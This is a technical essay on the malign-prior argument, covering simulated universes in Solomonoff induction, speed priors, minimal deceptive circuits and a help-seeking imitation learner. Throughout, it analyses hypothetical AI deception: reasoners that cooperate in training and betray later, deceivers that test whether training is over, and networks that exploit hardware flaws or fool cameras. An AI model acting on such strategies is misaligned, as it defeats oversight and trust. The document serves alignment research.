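Nobody can build this predictor, but a language model could reason about it. Nardo imagines a model that has learned to answer questions like Alice's. It may have learned to work out whether the box makes ice cream, or to work out what a machine that simulated every world would predict about the box. If the model has learned that gremlins could corrupt such a machine, the second method leads it to give Alice the corrupted answer. It could do this without simulating any gremlins, just by reading Christiano's post and following the argument. Nardo thinks both methods are probably equally valid generalizations from the model's training.

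The two methods could well agree on all the training data, since the gremlins would interfere only when they had something to gain, but that doesn't make the methods equally likely. The second involves everything in the first plus an imaginary machine and its weaknesses, so a bias toward simplicity or any pressure to save computation should favor the first. Nardo gives no reason for training to favor the second. Kosoy's version is stronger because it does give a reason, namely that the simulation hypothesis explains why the learner has its particular point of view. This leaves open whether a network would look for such an explanation.

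### Measurements of the implicit prior

At least one part of the case for transfer can be measured, which is whether networks favor simple explanations. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied small networks that take seven binary inputs and give one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a complete function is a list of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ such functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. The prior probability $P(f)$ of a function $f$ is the chance that a network with randomly chosen parameters computes it. The researchers estimated this for networks with ten layers by drawing 100 million random settings of the parameters. They measured each function's complexity $K(f)$ with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated patterns. Roughly,

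$$P(f)\propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

This has the same form as the Solomonoff prior, in which the probability of a function with complexity $K$ falls as about $2^{-K}$. The number of such functions grows as about $2^K$, so the two factors nearly cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. By contrast, a function picked uniformly at random would almost always be complex.

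To find out whether this bias helps networks learn, the researchers weakened it by drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set. When the target function was simple, networks with the strong bias made far fewer errors than those with the weaker one, even though the weaker bias still made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. A learner that chose at random among the functions that fit did no better than chance. All of them did badly on very complex targets. Networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs also generalized worse when the researchers weakened the bias, though those systems were too large for the full calculation.

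The study also bears on the objection that gradient descent adjusts one network and doesn't weigh all hypotheses. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior by a measure of how well functions fit the data, and the result closely predicted the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found over 1,000 training runs. To a first approximation, training one of these small networks is like drawing a single hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by prior weight and fit. The advantage ratio still matters for such a learner, because drawing only one hypothesis changes the form of the risk without removing it. With a ratio of 1/100, Solomonoff induction gives each lie a probability of about 1%, whereas a learner that draws one hypothesis would be entirely malign about 1% of the time and entirely honest otherwise.

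This may not hold for the largest models. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds to the one they measured. If so, the prior over random parameters is a poor predictor of what training produces in such models, and the objection about gradient descent regains some of its force.

The resemblance to the Solomonoff prior is also looser than the formula suggests. Mingard and colleagues think the connection is worth exploring, but Sterkenburg doubts that it means much, because they found a match with one kind of compression, and any predictor favors simplicity by some measure. He thinks it would be more useful to ask which kinds of data suit this bias and which don't.

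The malign-prior argument depends heavily on how simplicity is measured. Lempel-Ziv compression detects repetition but usually misses a hidden rule. If a short program prints a string after a long and intricate computation, Lempel-Ziv often can't compress the string, and a prior based on that measure will give it very little weight. The hypotheses in Christiano's attack are of this kind, with short laws and an enormous computation, so this simplicity bias gives simulators no advantage. The researchers report similar results with other measures of complexity, but any computable measure will miss some short descriptions.

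The functions are also too small to reveal simulators. Xu estimated that a Game of Life universe with an output channel takes about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, to specify. In this experiment, 128 bits is enough to list every answer, so a hypothesis that went through another universe would be no shorter than that list. The study is good evidence that some networks favor simple functions in a way that helps them generalize. It did not test whether a network can come to believe in simulators, or whether training produces internal reasoners with their own aims.

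Other researchers have deliberately tried to bring networks closer to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg cites 2024 work by Grau-Moya and colleagues as an example of the usual approach, which is to limit how many steps the programs may run. A network that learned such a limited version perfectly would, like cut-off induction, have too little time to simulate universes but perhaps enough to run an efficient internal reasoner.

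### Reasoners that training might select

Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, argues for the second claim without relying on simulators. A rich enough space of possible networks includes some that contain reasoners with harmful aims. Training is a powerful search that keeps only networks that score very well. Some networks containing harmful reasoners will score that well, so there is some chance that training will select one. This argument doesn't establish how large the chance is. Demski sees the core of the problem as the lack of a good argument that it is small.

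Demski complains that people try to dismiss the problem by finding a flaw in one story about how internal reasoners could arise. One person thought the danger applied to systems rewarded for reaching goals, much as evolution favors animals that reproduce, but not to networks trained only to predict. Demski answered that we have little idea of when internal reasoners arise, so we can't exempt these networks. This is a fair reply to the claim that they are safe, but it isn't evidence that they do develop such reasoners.

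A bias toward simplicity may not exclude scheming hypotheses. A scheming hypothesis ought to be longer than an honest one, because besides predicting the world it must contain aims, a way of planning, and enough understanding of its situation to know when to stop cooperating. But Demski points out that if the data describe people who pursue goals, the honest hypothesis must already represent goals and planning to predict those people. If the task is to predict text about the whole world, the honest hypothesis may also have to represent how people train and test AI systems. A scheming hypothesis could reuse all of this and might need only a short addition.

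If that addition took 20 bits, it would divide the scheming hypothesis's weight by about a million, and 1,000 bits would make the hypothesis negligible. An advantage elsewhere could outweigh a short addition, for instance if planning helped the network predict with fewer parameters. Demski gives no estimate of the addition's length and says that we know of no way to prove that the scheming hypothesis must be longer. The argument also doesn't show that training would add harmful aims to an honest predictor that already performed just as well without them.

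A similar dispute arose over Christiano's example of Alice. A model that first works out what is true and then decides what to say for its own purposes seems to do more work than one that reports the truth. A commenter objected that the honest model has a second step too, because it has to decide which of the many true things it could say are relevant, how precise to be and what to explain. The honest model chooses from a smaller set of answers, so it might still be faster, but the commenter didn't think this was obvious.

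The features of neural networks that count most heavily against simulators give much less protection against internal reasoners. Training data full of information about our world make it unnecessary to simulate other universes, but training on those data also favors networks that model people who plan and deceive. A partly built simulation of a universe is useless for prediction, whereas a slightly better planner may predict slightly better, so gradient descent could build a reasoner gradually. A network with enough computing power to predict what an intelligent person will do next may also have enough to do some planning. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss internal reasoners because simulators seem far-fetched.

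Kosoy suggested that a Cartesian learner might come to see itself as part of the world if one of its hypotheses were an internal reasoner that thought that way and aimed to be a successful hypothesis. This might help against simulators, who gain from the learner's need for a bridge rule, but the learner would then depend on a reasoner with its own aims. Kosoy noted that the reasoner would have to use less computation than the learner containing it, which would reduce performance. Kosoy had not worked out detailed examples of how the arrangement would go wrong.

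An internal reasoner might also do harm in ways that a theory of prediction doesn't cover. In the discussion of cut-off induction under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, someone pointed out that programs on a real computer can do more than output predictions, and might, for example, try to trick the hardware. Demski lists this as a separate concern and gives the example of a network that exploits a hardware flaw to raise its score during training.

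Anyone who wants to test for internal reasoners must first decide what to look for, and Demski considers several options. Researchers could treat betrayal as an ordinary failure to generalize and try to prove that a network will be accurate on new data. But a low overall error rate still allows a rare error at the wrong moment, so they might give more weight to errors that matter more. They could instead look inside the network for heavy planning or a compact representation of goals, but Demski isn't sure that ruling these out would rule out the bad behavior. The measurements by Mingard and colleagues use the first of these standards, average error. A network that answered 63 of the 64 test inputs correctly and gave a false answer to the one that mattered would have an error rate of less than 2%.

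## Penalizing computation

Before simulators can predict anything, life has to evolve in their universe and they have to study the learner's world. The Solomonoff prior does not depend on running time, so this delay does not reduce their weight. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, suggested that the problem comes from "too much compute", and suspected that it would disappear if a learner selected its hypotheses only for efficiency.

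Running time therefore looks like the attackers' weak point. The cut-offs discussed earlier exploit it crudely, by excluding every program that runs past a fixed limit. A speed prior instead lowers a program's weight gradually as its running time grows, so nobody has to choose a limit in advance, and a slow hypothesis can still end up with the most weight if it predicts well enough. Practical predictors may already favor speed, as nostalgebraist argued, but a speed prior makes the preference explicit, so we can calculate how it affects the attack.

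### Two speed priors

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first prior of this kind in *The Speed Prior* (2002). He wanted a computable alternative to the Solomonoff prior, not a defense against simulators. In a piece for Serious Science, he describes the speed prior as a reasonable way to turn resource limits into probabilities, and applies it to the history of our universe.

The definition uses a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, it runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. Shorter programs get more steps within a phase, and each new phase doubles the number of steps for every program. Writing $p\to_i x$ when $p$ manages to print the string $x$ in phase $i$, the prior is

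$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\to_i x}2^{-|p|}$$

Take a 10-bit program that needs $2^{20}$ steps to print the data. It first finishes in phase 30, which contributes $2^{-30}\times2^{-10}=2^{-40}$, and all the later phases together add the same amount again. The program's length counts twice, because a longer program finishes in a later phase and also gets a smaller share of that phase. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that this holds in general. If $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to print $x$, then up to a constant factor

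$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

They propose a variant that counts length only once:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

In this version, the penalty on a program is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so its weight halves each time its running time doubles.

### What the theorems guarantee

Solomonoff induction loses at most $|p|$ bits more than any program $p$ that predicts the data. The same reasoning gives a similar limit for $S_{Kt}$. If $p$ prints the first $n$ observations exactly, the learner's total loss on them is at most

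$$|p|+\log_2 t(p,x_{1:n})$$

The limit now rises slowly as data accumulate. For a 1,000-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps, the limit is 1,060 bits after about a billion observations.

Filan and colleagues also cover random sources. They assume that some algorithm can calculate the source's probabilities, at least to within a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the amount of data. If a predictor that knew the source would have an expected loss of $L_n$ over $n$ observations, then the extra loss from using $S_{Kt}$ is at most

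$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L_nD_n}$$

where $D_n$ grows no faster than $\log n$. Here the loss on each observation is between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong guess. Their other main results concern the time needed to calculate the priors to any desired relative accuracy.

| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a non-random sequence computable in polynomial time | at most proportional to $\log n$ | at most proportional to $\log n$ |
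| Extra loss on random sources of the kind described | no useful limit proved | at most about $\sqrt{n\log n}$ |
| Time to calculate, for any data | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time to calculate, on a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time for all data. Filan and colleagues prove this with the same strategy that Sterkenburg uses against computable predictors. If either prior were computable in polynomial time, it would fail on a polynomial-time sequence that it ought to learn. The prior with the better guarantee on random sources also takes longer to compute, and its doubly exponential running time is impractical.

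These theorems, like the guarantee for Solomonoff induction, do not specify when the learner makes its errors, so the defense has to come from the weights.

Another result in the paper is that, as data accumulate, the contribution of slow programs to $S_{Kt}$ becomes negligible compared with that of fast ones. This doesn't necessarily reduce the weight of simulators, because a program counts as slow only if the ratio of its running time to that of some accurate program increases without limit. Simulators need not meet this condition. If each new observation takes them a fixed number of steps, however large, their running time eventually grows in proportion to $n$, as an ordinary program's might.

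### A program 100 bits shorter and far slower

Suppose an honest program has printed all the data so far in $2^{40}$ steps. A malign program is 100 bits shorter but has taken $2^{160}$ steps, which makes it $2^{120}$ times slower. Under the Solomonoff prior, the malign program is 100 bits ahead and controls the prediction. Under $S_{Kt}$, it gains 100 bits for its length but loses 120 for its running time. That puts it 20 bits behind, with about a millionth of the honest program's weight.

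This is how the defense should work, but the result depends on details unrelated to whether a program is malign. Under Schmidhuber's original prior, the 100 bits count twice, and the malign program has an 80-bit advantage.

The penalty also depends on the choice of machine. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of this idea as a defense against deception, gives the example of a task that takes about $N\log N$ steps on a one-tape machine and $N$ steps on a two-tape machine. More generally, theorists expect running times on different reasonable kinds of machine to agree only up to a fixed power. If another machine needed the square root of the number of steps for both programs, the ratio between their running times would fall from $2^{120}$ to $2^{60}$, and the malign program would be 40 bits ahead.

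The amount of data also matters, because $t(p,x)$ counts all the steps since the program started. Suppose the malign program spent nearly all its $2^{160}$ steps on evolving life and very few on the observations. When the learner has seen a million times as much data, the honest program may have taken $2^{60}$ steps, while the malign one has taken only a little over $2^{160}$. The malign program is now $2^{100}$ times slower, and the two have equal weight. Because the malign program has to evolve a civilization only once, the penalty protects a learner less and less as its data accumulate.

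### The honest hypothesis pays too

In the earlier accounting, the anthropic update saves simulators $s$ bits and having simulators at all costs them $A$. With a speed prior of the $S_{Kt}$ kind, and with $t_m$ and $t_h$ as the running times of the malign and the true hypotheses, the malign side wins only if

$$s-A>\log_2\frac{t_m}{t_h}$$

Christiano guesses that simulators are ahead by about ten bits, so a thousandfold slowdown would cancel their lead. If both hypotheses worked by simulating the Earth in detail, the malign program would probably be slower by much more than that, because it has to run the simulators' whole universe, and the computer that simulates the Earth may be a tiny part of that universe.

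But if the true hypothesis simulates our universe, it also requires a lot of computation. Updating each of the Earth's $10^{51}$ electrons just once takes at least $10^{51}$ steps, a penalty of 169 bits under $S_{Kt}$. A program that uses rules of thumb can avoid most of this penalty, but it will be longer. The learner may then give most weight to a fast approximation, and simulators will have to compete with it.

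The speed prior is meant to exclude hypotheses that simulate an entire universe, but its logarithmic penalty on computation is too weak to do this in many cases. It penalizes a computation of $10^{120}$ steps by only 399 bits. If rules of thumb good enough to predict a camera feed take a million more bits to write down than a short program that simulates a universe in that many steps, the speed prior still strongly favors the simulation.

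A designer could make the penalty steeper by dividing by $t^c$, so that each doubling of running time adds $c$ bits to the penalty. For the million bits of rules to win, $c$ would have to be about 2,500. The same penalty would apply to every improvement that takes more computation, so a more accurate program that took twice as long as its rival would outweigh it only after saving 2,500 bits of loss. Filan and colleagues also note that the discount has to grow more slowly than exponentially with the amount of data, because even a predictor that treats every bit as a coin toss stays within an exponential factor of the truth.

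A weak penalty allows simulated universes to survive, and a strong one makes the learner predict less accurately. Christiano told Cohen that predicting a world whose physics takes more computation calls for a larger penalty. An intermediate penalty might keep the simulators from winning and still let the learner predict well, but nobody in these discussions has shown that one would.

### Attackers who find shortcuts

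If the penalty does push the learner toward fast approximations, simulated aliens might be the ones who find the best ones. Wei Dai and Christiano raised this concern in comments on a proposed design for a safe AI system (Cohen 2019, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*). Dai pointed out that a program simulating aliens who predict accurately might be short, and Christiano added that the aliens could convert a simple model of the world into a fast approximation of it.

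Suppose, with invented figures, that our physics takes 1,000 bits to specify and a good approximation takes 10,000. A program that contains the approximation must include all 10,000 bits. A program that contains the physics and a competent scientist can derive the approximation instead. Even if the derivation takes $10^{30}$ steps, it adds only 100 bits to the program's penalty under $S_{Kt}$. The second program has the smaller total penalty as long as the scientist takes fewer than 8,900 bits to specify.

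Cohen accepted that a speed prior includes programs that do science, and that they may perform very well. But Cohen thought that a program that only does science should be shorter than one that does science and then acts against the learner, and that the methods most useful to humanity have short descriptions. Christiano suspected that any method people could describe for finding good approximations would be slower or longer than some agent with its own aims. The shortest way to specify a good scientist might even be to specify a small world in which scientists evolve.

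A logarithmic penalty does surprisingly little to rule out a simple universe in which agents evolve. Suppose the universe takes 80 bits to specify, the low end of Xu's range, and produces capable agents after $2^{100}$ steps. The penalty adds 100 bits, for a total of 180, and writing a capable reasoner directly as a program would probably take far more. With $c$ at 2,500, the penalty for the same evolution rises to 250,000 bits, and the directly written reasoner has the lower total. A mild speed prior could therefore fail to exclude a simple universe in which agents evolve quickly. A steep one would exclude it but could still leave a compact reasoner whose aims nobody has checked.

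Cohen also pointed out that penalizing computation makes a prior harder for simulators to take over, because they have to guess how heavily the learner penalizes time. If they assume too light a penalty, they will use models that are accurate but slow, and lose weight for it; if they assume too heavy a penalty, more accurate rivals will overtake them. This may be only a small obstacle, though, since simulators could divide their weight among a range of penalties and lose only a few bits.

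Cohen's design later dropped the speed prior. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a learner that works in a sealed room and acts on its single most probable model of the world. A malign hypothesis controls everything this learner does if it is one bit ahead, but is harmless if it is one bit behind. The revised version penalizes memory instead of time, and its safety argument depends on an assumption about how much memory different models need. A memory penalty avoids the problem of computation that simulators need to do only once, because a universe takes up memory for as long as it runs. But it is no obstacle to a small universe in which life takes an extremely long time to evolve.

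Cut-off induction, which commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discussed in 2025, has a different weakness. It does not penalize running time below the limit $T$, so a compact reasoner that finishes just before $T$ is at no disadvantage to an honest program that finishes much sooner.

### Can the smallest circuit contain an agent?

Christiano's *Open question* considers only the efficiency part of the problem. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which computes one bit from one or two others. A circuit's size measures how much computation it does, since every gate operates once on each input. Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", an agent that predicts well only because doing so currently serves its purposes.

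Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit that predicts well can't contain an agent with its own agenda. Such an agent would have to consider whether to predict well, and decide to do so. A circuit that predicted without this step would be smaller, with no decision that could go the other way.

The intuition is hard to turn into a proof. "Daemon" is a vague term, and an agent's deliberation might be tangled up with its useful work or deliberately scrambled by cryptographic methods. No efficient procedure could then take the circuit and produce a smaller one without the agent, which rules out most of the obvious ways to prove the claim. Christiano didn't consider the question very important in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favor simplicity as well as speed, but he hoped that answering it would produce useful concepts.

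A commenter suggested a counterexample in which the pressure for a small circuit lets a simulated person change the circuit's output. The task is to predict what Paul will say after thinking for a given number of steps, up to $k$. The obvious circuit simulates $k$ steps and uses a selector to pick the answer from the right one. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always gives Paul's answer after $k$ steps. This works as long as the simulated Paul never uses his extra steps to change his answer on inputs that might come up in training, but he can change it on other inputs. Paul is in the circuit because the task was to predict him, so the example doesn't show that agents would appear in circuits for tasks that don't involve predicting one.

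Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gives an argument that doesn't need an agent in the task. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, starts with a collection of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit able to do them all works by learning. It searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that suits the task at hand, and then follows it. Suppose that on one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy. Hubinger then combines the $k$ tasks into a single large one that begins by picking one of them at random. If $V_i(\pi)$ is how well a circuit $\pi$ is expected to do on task $i$, its expected performance on the combined task is

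$$V_*(\pi)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}V_i(\pi)$$

The circuit already had to achieve this average, so the smallest circuit for the collection is also the smallest for the combined task. That circuit is deceptive whenever the bad task comes up. The combined task is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

The fastest search does not necessarily find the fastest policy. A search restricted to small policies might find only honest ones, but the restriction would require extra gates, and a preference for small circuits removes those gates. Hubinger calls this the problem of forwarding the guarantee, because the outer preference for efficiency does not carry over to the inner search.

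The proof is correct but contributes little to the conclusion. As a commenter observed, it never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work equally well for any other property. It doesn't use the search either. It only moves a problem from a collection of tasks to one task, so the case depends on its two premises.

The first premise is that learning can be the most efficient way to do many tasks. A commenter doubted this, because a circuit could skip the search by having the policy it would find built in. Hubinger answered that built-in policies take up more room as tasks are added, whereas a learning procedure stays about the same size. If each policy took 1,000 gates and a general learner took ten million, the learner would be smaller once there were more than 10,000 tasks. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. If the set of such functions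 is large enough, it is hard to do better than a general method such as gradient descent. The commenter still expected the best circuit to be a combination of very good shortcuts, but agreed that a lookup table would not be enough. Hubinger's reply seems right when the tasks are varied enough.

The second premise, that the inner search will find something deceptive, has less support. Hubinger argues that real data mostly favor simple explanations, so a fast learning procedure has to select policies partly for simplicity, and simple priors may be malign. This is the original dispute again, but with much less computing power available. The whole search has to fit inside the smallest circuit that does the job, which is too small to simulate a universe where life evolves. The argument is therefore evidence about internal reasoners but hardly applies to simulators from elsewhere. Hubinger concluded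 that penalizing computation might be part of a solution but can't be all of it.

Finding the smallest circuit may also be infeasible. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* cites a 2020 result by Santhanam that, given an unproved conjecture, ties the difficulty of this search to the existence of secure encryption. A training method that could always find the smallest circuit in reasonable time would make private-key cryptography impossible. If a practical method only gets close to the smallest circuit, its safety depends on how much larger the smallest deceptive circuit is.

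### Speed and simplicity together

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a forum post from April 2022, argues that the right mix of preferences for speed and simplicity would favor honesty. It compares three simple designs for a program that plans toward goals.

| Program | What it must store | What it must compute each time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | the goal that training rewards | a plan |
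| Deceiver that checks | that goal, a goal of its own, and a test for whether training is over | the test and a plan |
| Deceiver that works it out | only a very simple goal of its own, and a way to connect the task with the outside world | why it should cooperate, what training rewards, and a plan |

The deceiver that checks whether it is in training might look for something that could not appear there, such as the factors of a famous number that nobody has yet factored. It is slightly longer and slower than the honest program, so it loses under any mixture of preferences for short and fast programs. The deceiver that works out the goal that training rewards can be shorter than the honest program because it doesn't store that goal, but it is slower because it has to rediscover the goal each time. Whether it beats the honest program depends on how the prior weighs length against time. The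 post argues that storing a fact is usually penalized less than deriving it again, since deriving it means searching through several candidates.

With $S_{Kt}$, this is doubtful. If the deceiver saves 40 bits by not storing the goal, the honest program wins only if deriving the goal makes the deceiver about a trillion times slower. Considering a thousand candidates adds at most ten bits to the penalty. The post offers chess programs as rough evidence, because a few years of improvements in their methods match an exponential increase in computing power. But a logarithmic penalty turns an exponential increase into a modest number of bits, and a few years of improvements to a chess program surely take more bits than that to write down.

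The post's practical proposal is more convincing because it uses a limit on computation instead of a logarithmic penalty. Designers would train a network with very few steps of thought per action, and allow slightly more only if it can't do the task. The honest program can do the task fastest, so training should reach a limit that allows enough steps for the honest program but too few for a deceiver that has to work out what is wanted. The deceiver that checks might fit within the limit, but it is a longer program.

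Commenters questioned whether the gap in time is real. One argued that a competent planner has to work out what its situation calls for anyway, so discovering the goal may add almost no time. According to the post, the argument also fails for a network that keeps memories between tasks, because the network could work out its strategy once and reuse it, much as simulators have to evolve only once. Another commenter described an AI system that learns to guard diamonds and discovers that people check on them through cameras. The system might learn to fool the cameras without having any hidden goal, and the post's author agreed that the argument doesn't cover this case.

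A preference for speed may also make networks worse. The post quotes Hubinger's objection, which is based on double descent. As networks get larger, their errors on new data first fall, then rise to a peak around the size just large enough to fit the training data, and then fall again. Choosing the smallest network that fits the data puts its size near that peak. The post's author thinks a mild preference for speed would do little harm, whereas *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* summarizes Hubinger's view that favoring less computation would make a model uncompetitive. The bias toward simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured in 2025 doesn't settle this, because every function a given network can compute takes the same number of layers. A preference for speed would have to come from the designers' choice of network.

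The claim that deception requires extra thought is reasonable, and Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* treats it as the main argument against scheming among those about the finished model. The extra thought would give an honest program an advantage of unknown size. A prior could enlarge that advantage, but the calculations above show that a logarithmic penalty enlarges it very little.

### Reasoning about slow universes

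Kosoy's objection applies even if the penalty is perfectly chosen. Xu had thought a speed prior might help, but Kosoy replied that the attack doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction's lack of a penalty on running time. The being in Kosoy's wizard story never runs the simulators' universes, so such a penalty doesn't stop it from believing in them.

A speed prior penalizes the steps a program takes. If a program contains a fast general reasoner, the penalty covers only the reasoner's own thinking, even if it thinks about universes that would take $10^{120}$ steps to run. The reasoner might weigh those universes by simplicity alone, and could then conclude that it is probably in a simulation. This resembles Hubinger's forwarding problem, because the designers' preference for speed determines which reasoner they get without determining what it believes.

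Making the reasoner penalize slow universes as well might not help. Our own universe is enormous and would take a vast amount of computation to run. A much smaller universe, with simulators who compute only what the learner sees, could be simple and need much less computation. A reasoner that strongly preferred worlds that need little computation would then have a new reason to believe in simulators.

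As with neural networks, it is unclear whether a learner people actually build would reason this way. But Kosoy's objection identifies a kind of attack that no penalty on running time can prevent. Kosoy has tried to address it by changing the form of the hypotheses, for instance with a prior that gives bridge rules a separate budget.

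## Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

Some defenses leave malign hypotheses in the prior and try to keep them from doing harm. A malign hypothesis can mislead the learner only when its predictions differ from those of the true hypothesis, and the learner then has two plausible hypotheses that disagree. If the learner asks a human whenever this happens, it never acts on the false prediction, and the human's answer is evidence against the malign hypothesis.

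Asking for help requires a human who can supply the right answer, so it works most cleanly in imitation learning, where the learner predicts what a human would do. Michael Cohen announced a learner of this kind in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The "inner alignment problem" here is the danger that a learner's hypotheses contain agents with their own aims. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give the full construction and proofs in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022).

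### An imitator that underestimates

Earlier theories of imitation assumed that the environment restarts, which erases the effects of earlier mistakes. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, so their learner has one unbroken history. It starts out knowing nothing about the human it imitates, called the demonstrator, and can ask the demonstrator to choose the action at any step. A hypothesis assigns a probability to each action the demonstrator might take, given everything that has happened so far. The main assumption is realizability, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the demonstrator exactly.

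The learner updates its weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose. At each step it ranks the hypotheses by their current weights, $w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots$, and treats hypothesis $n$ as plausible if

$$w_n\ge\alpha\sum_{m\le n}w_m$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designers choose. For each action $a$, the learner then finds the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The learner asks the demonstrator with the probability that is left over:

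$$\theta=1-\sum_a\min_{\pi\ \text{plausible}}\pi(a)$$

Suppose four hypotheses have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so only the first three are plausible. The demonstrator can take action A or action B. The first two hypotheses give A probabilities of 90% and 80%, but the third gives it only 10%. The lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives is therefore 10% for both actions, so the learner takes each of them 10% of the time and asks for help the other 80%. If simulators control the third hypothesis and want the learner to do B, they have made it ask often but have not made it more likely to do B without asking, because the first hypothesis gives B only 10%.

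The demonstrator may also choose B when asked. If the heaviest hypothesis is true, the total probability of B is 10% plus 10% of 80%, or 18%, compared with 10% if the demonstrator had acted alone. In general, as long as the true hypothesis is plausible, no action becomes more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. An action the demonstrator would never take still has probability zero. But small increases can compound over many steps, so the safety of the whole history depends on how quickly $\theta$ shrinks.

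### The five theorems

Write $\delta$ for the prior weight of the true hypothesis, as before, $|A|$ for the number of possible actions, and $\theta_t$ for the chance of a question at step $t$. Most of the results depend on one constant:

$$C=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{\delta}+12\right)$$

Theorem 1 limits the questions. Over an infinite lifetime,

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\le C$$

The probability that the learner asks a question must therefore shrink toward zero, but it can shrink slowly enough that the learner never stops asking. For example, if $\theta_t$ fell as $1/\sqrt t$, the sum of its cubes would be finite, and the learner would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

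Theorem 2 concerns whether the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set:

$$P(\text{the true hypothesis is plausible at every step})\ge1-\frac{\alpha}{\delta}$$

If the designers set $\alpha$ to a thousandth of $\delta$, this probability is at least 99.9%. When the demonstrator's actions follow the true hypothesis, the reciprocal of that hypothesis's weight never rises on average. It starts at $1/\delta$, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/\delta$.

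The remaining theorems apply when the true hypothesis does stay plausible, and they require $\alpha$ to be smaller than $\delta$. Theorem 3 shows that the learner's own behavior converges to the demonstrator's. If $\pi_i(a)$ is the probability that the learner takes action $a$ without asking and $\pi_d(a)$ is the demonstrator's probability,

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big(\sum_a|\pi_i(a)-\pi_d(a)|\Big)^3\le\frac{C}{1-\alpha/\delta}$$

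This follows almost directly from Theorem 1. The learner never overestimates an action while the true hypothesis is plausible, so its total underestimate at each step is exactly $\theta_t$.

Theorem 4 compares whole histories. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much evidence a record of the first $t$ steps would provide, on average, that the imitator had been acting and not the demonstrator:

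$$\mathrm{KL}_t\le\frac{C^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/\delta)^2}-\log(1-\alpha/\delta)$$

The power of $t$ comes from the compounding. Each step adds at most about $\theta_t$ to the divergence, and $t$ numbers whose cubes add up to $C$ sum to at most $C^{1/3}t^{2/3}$. The total divergence may therefore grow without limit, but the average per step goes to zero.

Theorem 5 is the safety result. Let $B$ be any bad event in the first $t$ steps, and let $b$ be its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The probability that $B$ happens under the imitator while the true hypothesis stays plausible is at most

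$$\frac{t^2C}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2C}{27b}-3\log\log\Big(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}C^{1/3}}{3b^{1/3}}\Big)\right)^3}$$

This limit goes to zero as $b$ does, but only about as fast as the inverse cube of a logarithm. Cohen and colleagues value the result because it doesn't assume a limit on how bad an outcome can be. People may avoid an action completely because its consequences would be terrible, but an imitator whose error is low only on average could still take it.

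Theorems 4 and 5 also assume that the world and the demonstrator respond the same way to an action whether the learner or the demonstrator takes it. Kosoy noted in the discussion of Cohen's announcement that these are physically different events and an attack might exploit the difference.

### A test with a travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the learner with a simulated travel agency. An agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the agent answers yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 12 unknown probabilities with three possible values each, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, hypotheses about the agent. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as well as the correct set.

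With $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$, the researchers ran the learner for $2^{15}$ (32,768) steps with each of 20 random seeds. The learner asked the agent for help an average of 486.75 times, with a spread of 52.63, and no client quit. A client wants a recommendation at three-eighths of the steps, so the learner handled about 96% of the requests on its own.

At the thousandth step, for example, the best-supported hypothesis gave a certain combination of answers for the second client a probability of 22%, while other plausible hypotheses gave it from 11% to 44%. The learner was cautious and used the lowest, 11%.

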